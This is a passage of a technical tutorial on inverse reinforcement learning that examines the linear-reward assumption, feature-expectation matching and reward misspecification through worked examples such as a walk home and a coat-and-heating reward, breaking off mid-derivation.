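# The linear-reward assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, and what changes without it

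## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each state of the world a number, and represents what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward over time. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes later applications, including helicopter control learned from an expert pilot and the prediction of taxi routes. Economists had meanwhile been studying almost the same problem under the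 name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to know what they value.

Many of these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured properties of the state, and that only the weights are unknown.

### A walk home

A woman leaves her office every evening and walks home through a park, along a canal or down a main road. The *states* are the office, park, canal, road and home. At the office she has three *actions*, one per route, and everywhere else she can only carry on. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. If she heads for the canal or the road, she always gets there. If she heads for the park, one time in ten she finds the gate shut and has to take the road. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action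 in each state, possibly with some randomness, such as "always head for the park" or "toss a coin between canal and road".

Suppose her reward is 2 in the park, 1 on the canal, −1 on the road, and 0 at the office and at home. *Discounting* multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In this example, γ = 0.9. The *return* is the discounted total, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, and the *value* of a policy is its average return. Heading for the park has a value of 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1)) = 1.53. Heading for the canal has a value of 0.9 and heading for the road −0.9, so the optimal policy is to head for the park. The states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and reward together form a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

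### The problem in reverse

Suppose an observer knows the map, the odds on the gate and the discount factor, but not the rewards. The observer sees the woman head for the park every evening and tries to work out which rewards would make that the best thing to do.

Heading for the park has to be at least as good as each alternative, which here comes to two conditions: R(park) ≥ R(road), and 0.9·R(park) + 0.1·R(road) ≥ R(canal). Ng and Russell proved the general version for any finite set of states. Relabel the actions so that the expert (the usual word for the agent under observation) always takes action a₁. Write P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

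(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The vector (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the expert keeps taking a₁. The difference in front of it compares where a₁ leads, on average, with where a leads. Each inequality therefore means that taking a instead of a₁ once, in a given state, would not have increased the expert's expected return. The rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities form the *feasible set*.

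The problem is that the feasible set is so large. It always includes the all-zero reward, because if every walk is worth nothing, all behaviour is optimal. It also includes any constant reward, as Juneja (2020) notes in a review of the paper. Brown adds, in the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, that multiplying a reward that fits by a positive number and adding a constant gives another that fits equally well. Requiring the expert's policy to be the *only* optimal one removes the all-zero reward but not much else. Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass this stricter test. Watching for longer doesn't help either, because after a thousand more evenings in the park the observer still has the same two inequalities.

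Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences about what a reward should look like. Among the feasible rewards, they picked the one under which the expert's action beats the next best action by the widest margin, summed over the states. They also capped the size of any single reward and penalised the total size, which pushes the reward to zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the penalty is too strong, the solution is again zero in every state, and Vaidyanath reports that the best setting is just below the threshold where this happens. The preferences are reasonable, but nothing in the walker's behaviour supports them.

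### Why a weighted sum

Listing one reward per state works for five states. A city map with 50,000 street segments has 50,000 unknowns, and if the state includes a continuous quantity such as speed there are infinitely many. The unknown is then an arbitrary function of several real variables. A search over all such functions calls for the calculus of variations, an approach that Ng and Russell considered, in Juneja's paraphrase, "algorithmically problematic". So they restricted the reward to the form

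R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

Each φᵢ is a *feature*, a measured property of the state. The designer chooses the features beforehand, so the learner has to find only the weights w. For the walk home, the features might be greenery and traffic noise, which leaves two weights to find however large the city is. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a car's average speed, which can be used instead of its position at every moment. In the helicopter work that Arora and Doshi describe, 24 features were enough to capture an expert pilot's preferences.

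The linear form also keeps the linear programme alive. A return is a sum of rewards, and each reward is a weighted sum of features, so the weights come outside the average:

V^π = w₁V₁^π + w₂V₂^π + … + w_dV_d^π,

where Vᵢ^π is what policy π would earn if feature i were the entire reward. (These d numbers are the policy's *feature expectations*.) A learner can estimate them by simulating the policy, without knowing w, and any comparison between two policies then becomes a linear inequality in the weights. Ng and Russell's third algorithm, for the case where the observer has only recorded walks, relies on this. It starts with one random policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats that policy by most. It then solves the forward problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list of rivals, and repeats. A university lecture by Martin mentions one more advantage: weights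 fitted on a sample of states also assign rewards to states outside the sample.

These reasons are all computational, and none is evidence that people or animals value things as weighted sums. Ng and Russell allowed for the assumption being wrong. Because the restricted class might contain no reward under which the expert is optimal, they let the fitted reward violate the optimality conditions and penalised each violation at double weight.

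The linear form doesn't rule out the all-zero reward either, because a weighted sum can have every weight set to zero. Restricting the search to linear rewards makes it manageable, but the preference for wide margins excludes the useless answers.

### What counts as success

If many rewards fit the same behaviour, it matters what the learner needs the reward for. There are three standards to keep apart.

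- *Recovering the reward*: the learned function equals the true one, up to changes that everyone has agreed to ignore, such as a change of units.
- *Recovering the order of policies*: for any two policies, the one with the higher value under the learned reward also has the higher value under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* supplies the matching notion of failure, a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite ways.
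- *Recovering a good policy*: the policy that is best under the learned reward earns close to the most true reward possible. The shortfall is the *regret*.

A learner with the right reward has the right order of policies, and a learner with the right order has a best policy. Neither converse holds, as the walk home shows. Suppose the learner gets the park right but swaps the rewards of the other two routes, giving the canal −1 and the road 1. The best policy is still to head for the park, so the regret is zero. But if the park closes, a planner using the learned reward takes the road, for a true return of −0.9, when the canal would have given 0.9.

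Suppose instead that the learner gets every route right but assigns the office a reward of 7. Every walk starts at the office and leaves it at once, so the extra 7 lands on all policies equally and their order is exactly right. Now let the woman stay at the office for as long as she likes. Under the true reward, staying is worth 0 and she should leave for the park. Under the learned reward, staying forever is worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70, and the planner never goes home. (Potential shaping, which adds differences of a function of the state to the reward, is the best-known family of changes that leave optimal behaviour as it was.)

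Imitating an expert in the same environment requires only a good policy, and may not require a reward at all. A learner can copy the expert's choices state by state, which Brown says takes little computation, though small errors compound. Prediction can require more. An observer can forecast the woman's walk tomorrow by counting her past walks, including any mistakes. But to forecast what she will do when the park closes, the observer has to know how she ranks the remaining options, which requires knowing the order of policies. Transfer to a new environment requires the reward itself, at least where the new environment lets policies differ in ways the old one did not.

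This is awkward for the field because transfer is the main argument for learning a reward. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and Arora and Doshi observe that even a change in transition noise can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. Yet Dvijotham and Todorov remarked in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that most earlier algorithms recovered only the expert's policy. Their method also recovers the costs, but only because they use a special class of decision processes in which the policy uniquely determines the costs.

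The usual measure of success also applies the least demanding standard. Arora and Doshi reject comparing the rewards directly, because harmless rescaling looks like error and a small difference in a few states can change behaviour a great deal. Counting the states where the expert's policy and the learned one disagree is no better, since one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. They instead use the difference in true value between the two policies. This is a sound test of imitation but a weak test of transfer because, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* explains, it covers only the test environment, and the same reward may lead to very different behaviour in a slightly different one. The measure also cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failure to optimise a good one.

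*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the best reward to return depends on the application and may even lie outside the feasible set.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far the woman has been a perfect optimiser. Real demonstrators are not, and most current methods assume someone *noisily rational*, who chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The usual model is

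P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions and β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. With the values above and β = 1, the woman heads for the park on 62% of evenings, the canal on 33% and the road on 5%. At β = 5 the figures are 96%, 4% and practically never.

Kang gives two explanations for the formula, in a version where later choices are also noisy. Economists assume that each option comes with a random shock that the woman can see but the observer can't, so she is optimising perfectly given what she knows. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. When the scales match, the two explanations predict identical behaviour, so no number of recorded choices could tell them apart.

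The walker's mistakes help the observer infer her reward. If she always chose the park, the observer could not rank the canal and the road. The noisy walker takes the canal about six times as often as the road, and the observer can compute the gap between their values from that ratio. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because under it she would take each route one evening in three. Some ambiguity remains, because doubling every reward while halving β leaves her choice probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to all rewards. The method also requires her errors to follow the distribution the formula assumes. For example, if she takes the canal on Tuesdays to meet a friend, the observer will conclude that she likes canals.

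The same formula with only two options is the *Bradley-Terry model* of pairwise choice. Let G(τ) be the total reward along a recorded trajectory τ. The probability that a judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(G(τ₁)) / (exp(G(τ₁)) + exp(G(τ₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))).

A walk that gets into the park has a discounted total of 1.8 and a canal walk has 0.9, so the judge should prefer the park walk about 71% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Brown says this model is the basis of the training objective in T-REX, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better.

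T-REX also replaces the weighted sum R(s) = w·φ(s) with a neural network, which makes the linear assumption hard to judge separately. Judging it requires knowing what linearity makes possible, what it prevents a learner from recovering (the reward, the order of policies or just a good policy), and what changes when the reward may be any function a network can compute. The answers depend on how expressive the class of rewards is, how much even unlimited data can determine, and whether the learner gets plain demonstrations, ranked ones, or recordings that show states but not actions. A method that changes several of these at once may do better than its predecessors without showing that linearity limited them.

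## What a linear reward can and cannot express

A linear reward is linear in its features, but it need not be linear in the state, because a feature can be any function of the state. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a driving simulator to test their method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The nearest car in the learner's lane is at a signed distance x, in car lengths, and x = 0 is a collision. If x itself were the feature, the reward would be w·x plus a constant, and a collision would always earn the average of what x = −1 and x = +1 earn. No value of w could then describe a driver who avoids collisions, or one who seeks them out.

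Abbeel and Ng instead used ten features for distance, one for each car length from −7 to +2. Each feature is an *indicator*, meaning it is 1 when the nearest car is at that distance and 0 otherwise. Collisions now have their own weight. The method fitted a collision weight of −0.077 from two minutes of careful driving and 0.234 from two minutes of hitting as many cars as possible. The reward is still a weighted sum, but it can now take any value at each of the ten distances.

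### The argument that nothing is lost

At the extreme, every state has its own indicator feature, so that φᵢ(s) is 1 in state i and 0 everywhere else. If each weight wᵢ is the true reward of state i, then w·φ(s) equals the true reward in every state. Every reward function on a finite state space is therefore linear in some set of features. Abbeel and Ng make this point with one feature per state-action pair, and conclude that the linear assumption is "fairly unrestrictive" when the features are rich enough. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and write that the linear form does not affect expressiveness, because φ can be non-linear.

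An even simpler construction uses the true reward as the only feature, with a weight of 1. It is just as valid, and it makes the weakness of the argument obvious. Every reward is linear in some set of features, but the designer has to choose the features before anyone knows the reward. On N states, the possible rewards form an N-dimensional space, and d features span at most d of those dimensions. With fewer features than states, almost no reward can be written as a linear combination of the features. In the walk home example, greenery and traffic noise span two of the five dimensions. On a continuous state space, no finite set of features can express every reward.

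With one indicator feature per state, a linear reward can express any reward over states, but it loses most of the generalization that features are meant to provide. The weight on a street's indicator applies only to that street. If the demonstrations contain no information about a street, its weight comes from the learner's built-in preferences, such as a preference for small rewards. None of the weights carry over to a new city. A weight on greenery, by contrast, applies to any street whose greenery someone has measured.

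Indicators may also require many more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that their method comes within ε of the expert's return, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number m of recorded trajectories satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear. In one experiment they used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, grouped into 64 square blocks with one indicator per block. With one indicator per cell there would be 16,384 features, and for δ = 0.05 the bound would be more than 400 times as large. The bound gives a sufficient number, so the real requirement might grow more slowly. But the experiment points the same way: when Abbeel and Ng told the learner in advance which blocks carried any reward, it needed fewer demonstrations.

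### Who still defends linear rewards

The "no loss" argument therefore moves the difficulty from the form of the reward to the choice of features. Arora and Doshi note that accuracy depends on features that cover every aspect of the expert's preferences and distinguish those aspects from one another. They list the basic features among the inputs that people still have to supply by hand.

The most recent defence accepts this and tries to make the choice systematic. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn a description of a task into a linear reward in three steps:

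1. The designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters, until "avoid traffic" has become "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds.
2. An algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for the rest, using a graph of which quantities cause which.
3. A person compares pairs of invented trips, and the answers determine the weights.

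Linearity helps in the third step because each answer rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane through the origin, so the remaining weights always form a convex region. For a given precision, the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Shi and Knox say that this geometry makes sense only for linear rewards. They also value being able to read the weights, and they repeat the view from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a linear form is generally sufficient if the features capture the non-linearity.

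Two of the three steps are for choosing the features, which seems about the right share of the work. But the steps don't fully solve the problem. For the objective "minimise passenger discomfort", the example given of a measurable quantity is passenger satisfaction, as a single number, which is close to using the unknown reward as its own feature.

Another computational reason is that feature expectations do not depend on the weights. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, rely on this in a simulated delivery task with six features. They calculate the feature expectations of a set of policies once, from every state, and reuse them for each new weight vector. (Feature expectations calculated from each state go by the name *successor features*.)

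A linear reward can also be learned from less data when the true reward is linear. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners on small grids where the true reward was linear in three features, and tested them on new grids with the same features. A linear learner reached optimal performance after 5 training examples, while learners that used products of two or three features needed at least 25. Vroman had seen no such difference when testing in the environment that produced the demonstrations, which is the usual test.

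Vroman also observes that the best linear fit often produces the right behaviour even when the true reward is non-linear. Arora and Doshi likewise call the linear form adequate in many domains, but think it may be too simple for complex tasks, especially when the input is raw sensor data.

### Two features that defeat every choice of weights

A linear reward can fail completely even with only two binary features. Suppose someone is comfortable with either a coat or heating, but too cold with neither and too hot with both. Let a be 1 if the coat is on and b be 1 if the heating is on, with each 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. We label each state by its values of a and b, so 10 means a coat and no heating. Suppose also that the person can move directly to any of the four states and stay there, so that their choices reveal which states are better.

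A linear reward has the form R = w_a·a + w_b·b + c. An observer who sees the person prefer 10 and 01 to both 00 and 11 can write down four conditions:

- 10 is at least as good as 00, so w_a ≥ 0.
- 01 is at least as good as 00, so w_b ≥ 0.
- 10 is at least as good as 11, so w_a ≥ w_a + w_b, which means w_b ≤ 0.
- 01 is at least as good as 11, so w_b ≥ w_a + w_b, which means w_a ≤ 0.

Both weights must be zero, and the constant c cancels out of every comparison. The only linear reward that fits is therefore the same in every state, and a constant reward fits any behaviour. If the learner requires strict preferences, no linear reward fits. More data can't change this, and a general theorem describes when the feasible set shrinks in this way.

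Adding the product ab as a third feature repairs the problem, because

R = a + b − 2ab

equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the states 00, 10, 01 and 11. The reward is still linear, now in three features. But the repair requires a designer who suspects that the coat and the heating interact. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairwise products, which is manageable. They have more than a million products of all sizes, and including them all amounts to one weight per state again.

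A weighted sum can also fail even when it ranks the best states highest. Suppose a state is worth 1 if it is both red and striped, and 0 otherwise. Equal positive weights on the two features rank red striped states highest. But they also give states that are only red or only striped half as much reward, and the return adds up those rewards even though the true reward there is 0.

Vroman built a ten-state environment where this ruins the policy. From the start, going down leads to a loop with a red striped state every third step. Going right or up leads to a loop that alternates between red and striped states, and going left earns nothing. Let x be the weight on red and y the weight on striped. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring a small chance that each move fails, the returns are:

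| First action | Return under a linear reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 2.69(x + y) | 2.69 |
| Right | 4.74x + 4.26y | 0 |
| Up | 4.26x + 4.74y | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 0 |

The returns for right and up average 4.5(x + y). If x + y is positive, going right or up is better than going down. If it is zero or negative, going left is at least as good as going down. So no weights make going down, the correct action, the unique best one. In Vroman's experiment, one linear learner always chose a wrong action at the start and did worse than random. Another gave both features a weight of zero and moved at random. A decision-tree learner needed only a few demonstrations to find a reward that made it act optimally. That reward was correctly highest in the red striped states, but it was also fairly high in white states whose true reward is 0.

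A method that can represent non-linear rewards can still fail to learn one. Vroman also tested an "exactly one" reward in a grid where the agent pushes a block between rooms. The agent earned the reward when it was in the red room or the block was in the blue room, but not both. Two learners succeeded, one based on a neural network and the other on Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. An earlier method that also used Gaussian processes to represent non-linear rewards did no better than random.

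### Thresholds, saturation and set points

A reward can be non-linear because features interact, or because the effect of a single quantity on the reward is not a straight line.

Traffic noise may not bother the walker until it passes, say, 60 decibels. A reward linear in decibels penalises the step from 30 to 40 as heavily as the step from 60 to 70. An indicator for "above 60 decibels" fixes this, but the threshold is part of the feature, so adjusting the weights can't change it. A designer who doesn't know the threshold can use several indicators for different noise levels, as Abbeel and Ng did for distance, but this adds more weights to learn.

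Her enjoyment of trees on a street may *saturate*, with the first ten pleasing her and the next hundred making no difference. A reward with a positive weight on the number of trees would predict that she crosses town to reach a street with two hundred of them. The number of trees capped at ten is a better feature, if ten is the right cap.

Temperature has a *set point*, a best value with worse ones on either side. A reward linear in temperature always prefers one extreme. If the penalty is quadratic, adding the square of the temperature as a feature fixes this. The reward −(x − 21)², for example, expands to −x² + 42x − 441, which is linear in x and x². For any weights w₁ on x and w₂ on x², with w₂ negative, the peak is at −w₁/(2w₂), so the learner can find the set point and the designer doesn't need to know it. The coat and the heating also have a set point, one source of warmth, since their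 reward equals 1 − |a + b − 1|. A single weight is enough if the feature is |a + b − 1|, the difference between the number of sources and one.

Shi and Knox assume by default that a larger value of each measurement is better, and they allow negative weights where it is worse. With either sign, increasing a measurement always changes the reward in the same direction. A quantity with a set point therefore has to be included as a distance from that point, which the designer must already know.

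### Three assumptions that a network keeps

A neural network can represent all of these shapes, but replacing the weighted sum with a network changes only the function that assigns a number to each state. Most inverse reinforcement learning also makes three assumptions about how those numbers relate to behaviour, and people sometimes blame linearity for failures that these assumptions cause.

*Return is a sum over time.* Suppose a walker judges a walk along two streets by the louder one. She then finds a quiet street followed by a loud one just as bad as two loud streets. For the sums to agree, R(quiet) + γR(loud) must equal R(loud) + γR(loud), so R(quiet) = R(loud). But she prefers two quiet streets to two loud ones, which requires R(quiet) > R(loud). No reward function of the individual street can satisfy both conditions, even if it is a deep neural network. A linear reward can avoid this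 assumption if its features describe whole trips. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a feature, which is a maximum over the trip rather than a sum.

*Reward depends only on the current state.* The walker values passing a post box only when she has a letter to post. If the state records only her location, the post box must have the same reward every evening. Adding whether she is carrying a letter to the state fixes this, and adding the loudest street so far would fix the previous example. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network would not fix either example if the network still sees only her location.

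*The agent is neutral to risk.* In the walk home, heading for the park leads to the road one time in ten. A very cautious walker might judge each plan by its worst outcome. She would then rank heading for the park no higher than heading for the road, even though she likes the park more. No reward function reproduces these preferences if the learner assumes that she maximises average return, because 0.9·R(park) + 0.1·R(road) is greater than R(road) whenever R(park) is greater than R(road).

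Learning from comparisons usually adds the Bradley-Terry assumption that the judge tends to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues give an example with a speeding car. In one clip, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because it leaves out the crash, but they suspect most people would prefer the second. They propose that people judge a clip by how much less return its decisions yield than optimal ones would.

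They tested the two models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people in the delivery task. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for their model and 0.62 for the total-reward model. Treating every comparison as a coin toss would give 0.69. Both models used the task's true reward, so the form of the reward cannot explain the gap between them.

### Fixed features and learned features

The contrast between a linear reward and a network reward is also less sharp than it sounds. A typical reward network ends with a weighted sum:

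R(s) = w·h_θ(s) + c.

Here h_θ(s) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the state, and θ is all the weights in those layers. The output is linear in h_θ(s), so a network reward is a linear reward whose features are learned.

The coat and the heating need only two such features. A common type of network unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Let

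h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1).

Over the states 00, 10, 01 and 11, h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and h₂ takes 0, 0, 0 and 1. On these four states, h₂ equals the product ab, and h₁ − 2h₂ is the correct reward. This is the same fix as before, except that training can find the product without a designer having to think of it.

If the earlier layers of a reward network are frozen and only the last layer continues training, the reward is again linear in its features. Bayesian REX uses this approach to infer rewards from ranked demonstrations. A linear reward therefore differs from a fully trained network in that its features stay fixed while the reward is being learned.

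The computational advantages depend on fixed features. If two weight vectors are both consistent with a person's comparison of two trips, so is their average, so the weights consistent with the comparison form a convex region. If two networks are both consistent with it, a network made by averaging all their weights may not be, because averaging also changes the features. The learner also has to recalculate the feature expectations of every stored policy each time θ changes.

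Learned features are still limited by the input. Vroman's learners received "red" and "striped" as inputs and only had to discover how the two combine. If the input had omitted the stripes, neither the network nor the weighted sum could have learned a reward that depends on them. Arora and Doshi credit networks with removing the need to engineer features by hand, but this works only if the raw input contains what the reward depends on. A camera image would contain the stripes, but also shadows, background and other details irrelevant to the reward, and the learner would have to separate the stripes from these using the same demonstrations.

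## Matching feature expectations when the reward is not linear

If the reward is linear in features that a learner can measure, the learner can do as well as an expert without ever finding out what the expert wants. The reason is the identity behind Ng and Russell's third algorithm, in which the weights come outside the average:

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

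Here μ(π) is the list of the policy's feature expectations. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always keeps a yes-or-no feature at 1 has a feature expectation of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for that feature, and a policy that keeps it at 1 half the time has a feature expectation of 5.

In this identity, w describes the expert's reward, and μ(π) describes the behavior of a policy π. Two policies with the same μ have the same value for every w. A learner can therefore aim to match the expert's feature expectations μ_E, estimated from recordings, without knowing w.

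### Abbeel and Ng's guarantee

An exact match is rarely possible with finite data. Suppose instead that μ(π) is within a distance η of μ_E. For any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ η,

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The learner does nearly as well as the expert whichever of these weight vectors is the true one. Abbeel and Ng find such a policy as follows:

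1. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most η.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

This resembles Ng and Russell's third algorithm, but limiting the length of w makes the margin equal to the distance from μ_E to the nearest weighted average of the feature expectations on the list. Since w points from that average toward μ_E, each round adds the policy whose feature expectations go furthest in that direction. With k features, the number of rounds is at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²η²) · log(k/((1 − γ)η)).

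A mixture of the policies on the list matches the expert, even if no single policy does. The learner picks one policy at random at the start of each run, with suitable probabilities, and follows it to the end. Alternatively, a person can look through the list and choose a policy, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving simulator. The policy they chose to imitate the driver who hit other cars had a collision frequency of 0.133, close to the driver's 0.117, but it spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47%. They had no true reward for these driving styles, so they could not check the returns.

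The guarantee holds even if the weights from the last round don't resemble the true ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the result in this form.

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that the guarantee, which relies on a limit on the weights, assumes the designer knows the right scale for each feature. If the designer records street length in kilometres instead of metres, the true weight on length has to be 1,000 times as large to give the same reward. A mismatch of η in that feature can then reduce the reward by 1,000η.

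### A game and a convex problem

Matching also has a drawback when the expert is bad, because the learner will be almost equally bad. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use the same identity to avoid this. They assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, so that the features can be signed to make every true weight non-negative, and they scale the weights to sum to 1. The learner then chooses the policy that maximises

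the smallest value, over all such w, of w·μ(π) − w·μ_E.

This is a zero-sum game between the learner and an opponent who picks the weights. The learner can always guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0, because for any fixed weights, an optimal policy does at least as well as the expert. Sometimes it can guarantee more. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this behavior. The game-based method produced a policy that drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road.

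Another difficulty is that many policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature totals, they take the one with the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

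P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where f is the list of feature totals along the path and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the more general version, for actions with uncertain outcomes, and show where θ comes from. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, the prices that an optimiser attaches to its constraints, with one for each feature it has to match. A designer who decides which averages to match has therefore already chosen a linear reward.

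Finding θ is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The learner minimises log Z(θ) − θ·f_E, where f_E is the expert's average feature totals. The first term is the maximum, over all distributions of paths, of the entropy plus θ·(average feature totals). For a fixed distribution, this sum is a linear function of θ plus a constant, and the maximum of such functions is convex. Subtracting θ·f_E, which is linear, keeps the objective convex. Its gradient is the learner's average feature totals minus the expert's, so at the minimum the two match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

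The argument fails if the reward is a non-linear function of θ, as in a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the method then can't be justified as feature matching either, although it still seems to work well in practice.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the linear version on more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving in Pittsburgh, using 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route, and between 75.3% and 77.7% for the other learned models. None of the learned models had a non-linear reward, so the comparison can't show whether linearity made them less accurate.

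*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach, inferring the preferences of several groups of experts at once with linear rewards and the same gradient. Each cell in its test grid has exactly one of four terrain types, so every reward based on terrain is linear and the assumption rules none of them out.

### Equal feature expectations, unequal returns

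The linear-reward assumption is false in the coat and heating example, where the true reward is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Let γ = 0.9, and count time from the first state the person chooses. An expert who picks 10 or 01 at random at every step has each of them on half the time, so μ_E = (5, 5). A learner who picks 00 or 11 at random also has each of them on half the time.

| Policy | Feature expectations | True return |
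|---|---|---|
| Expert: 10 or 01 at random | (5, 5) | 10 |
| 00 or 11 at random | (5, 5) | 0 |
| Any of the four states at random | (5, 5) | 5 |
| Always 11 | (10, 10) | 0 |

The expert earns the highest possible return and the 00-or-11 learner earns the lowest, even though their feature expectations match exactly. The two policies therefore have the same value under every reward that is linear in the features.

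The three methods fail in different ways. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy. If that policy chooses each of the four states with equal probability, the margin is zero and the algorithm stops in the first round with a policy that earns half the expert's return. Maximum-entropy learning always ends up at this uniform policy, because it is the most random policy and satisfies the constraints. Both learned weights are zero.

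Syed and Schapire's method does worse if the designer assumes that warmth is good and gives both features a positive sign. The method then chooses 11 forever, which beats the expert by 5 under every permitted weight vector. But its true return is 0, which is 10 less than the expert's.

More demonstrations would not help, because the feature expectations are already exact. The demonstrations show that the expert never enters 00 or 11, but the learner discards this information by reducing them to two averages. With the product ab as a third feature, the expert's feature expectations are (5, 5, 0) and the 00-or-11 learner's are (5, 5, 5), so they no longer match.

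*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes matching as minimising the learner's worst shortfall against the expert over a set of linear costs (a cost is a negative reward). Doing well on every cost in the set does not guarantee doing well on a cost outside it. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise warns that the guarantee disappears when the true cost is outside the set.

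At the other extreme, a learner could match the expert's *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times that the expert takes each action in each state. This is feature matching with one indicator feature per state-action pair, and it gives the learner the same return as the expert under every reward that depends on the state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an exact match is impractical in a large environment, because most pairs never appear in a finite set of demonstrations and the learner would have to avoid all of them for lack of data.

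Theorists have mostly kept the assumption that the reward class contains the true reward. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) defends linear costs by arguing that the true cost usually depends on a few key properties and that a learner can extract suitable features from raw observations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) deals with a different kind of misspecification, in which the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, but still assumes that the true reward is in the class.

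### The cost of a residual

Most real rewards are presumably neither exactly linear in the designer's features nor as far from linear as the coat and the heating. Write the true reward as a linear part plus a residual,

R*(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), with |e(s)| ≤ ε in every state.

The value identity still applies to the linear part, so the gap between the expert's true return and the learner's is

V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + E_{π_E}[Σ γ^t e(s_t)] − E_π[Σ γ^t e(s_t)].

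The discount factors sum to 1/(1 − γ), so neither of the last two terms can be larger than ε/(1 − γ) in size. At worst they have opposite signs and both count against the learner. Therefore

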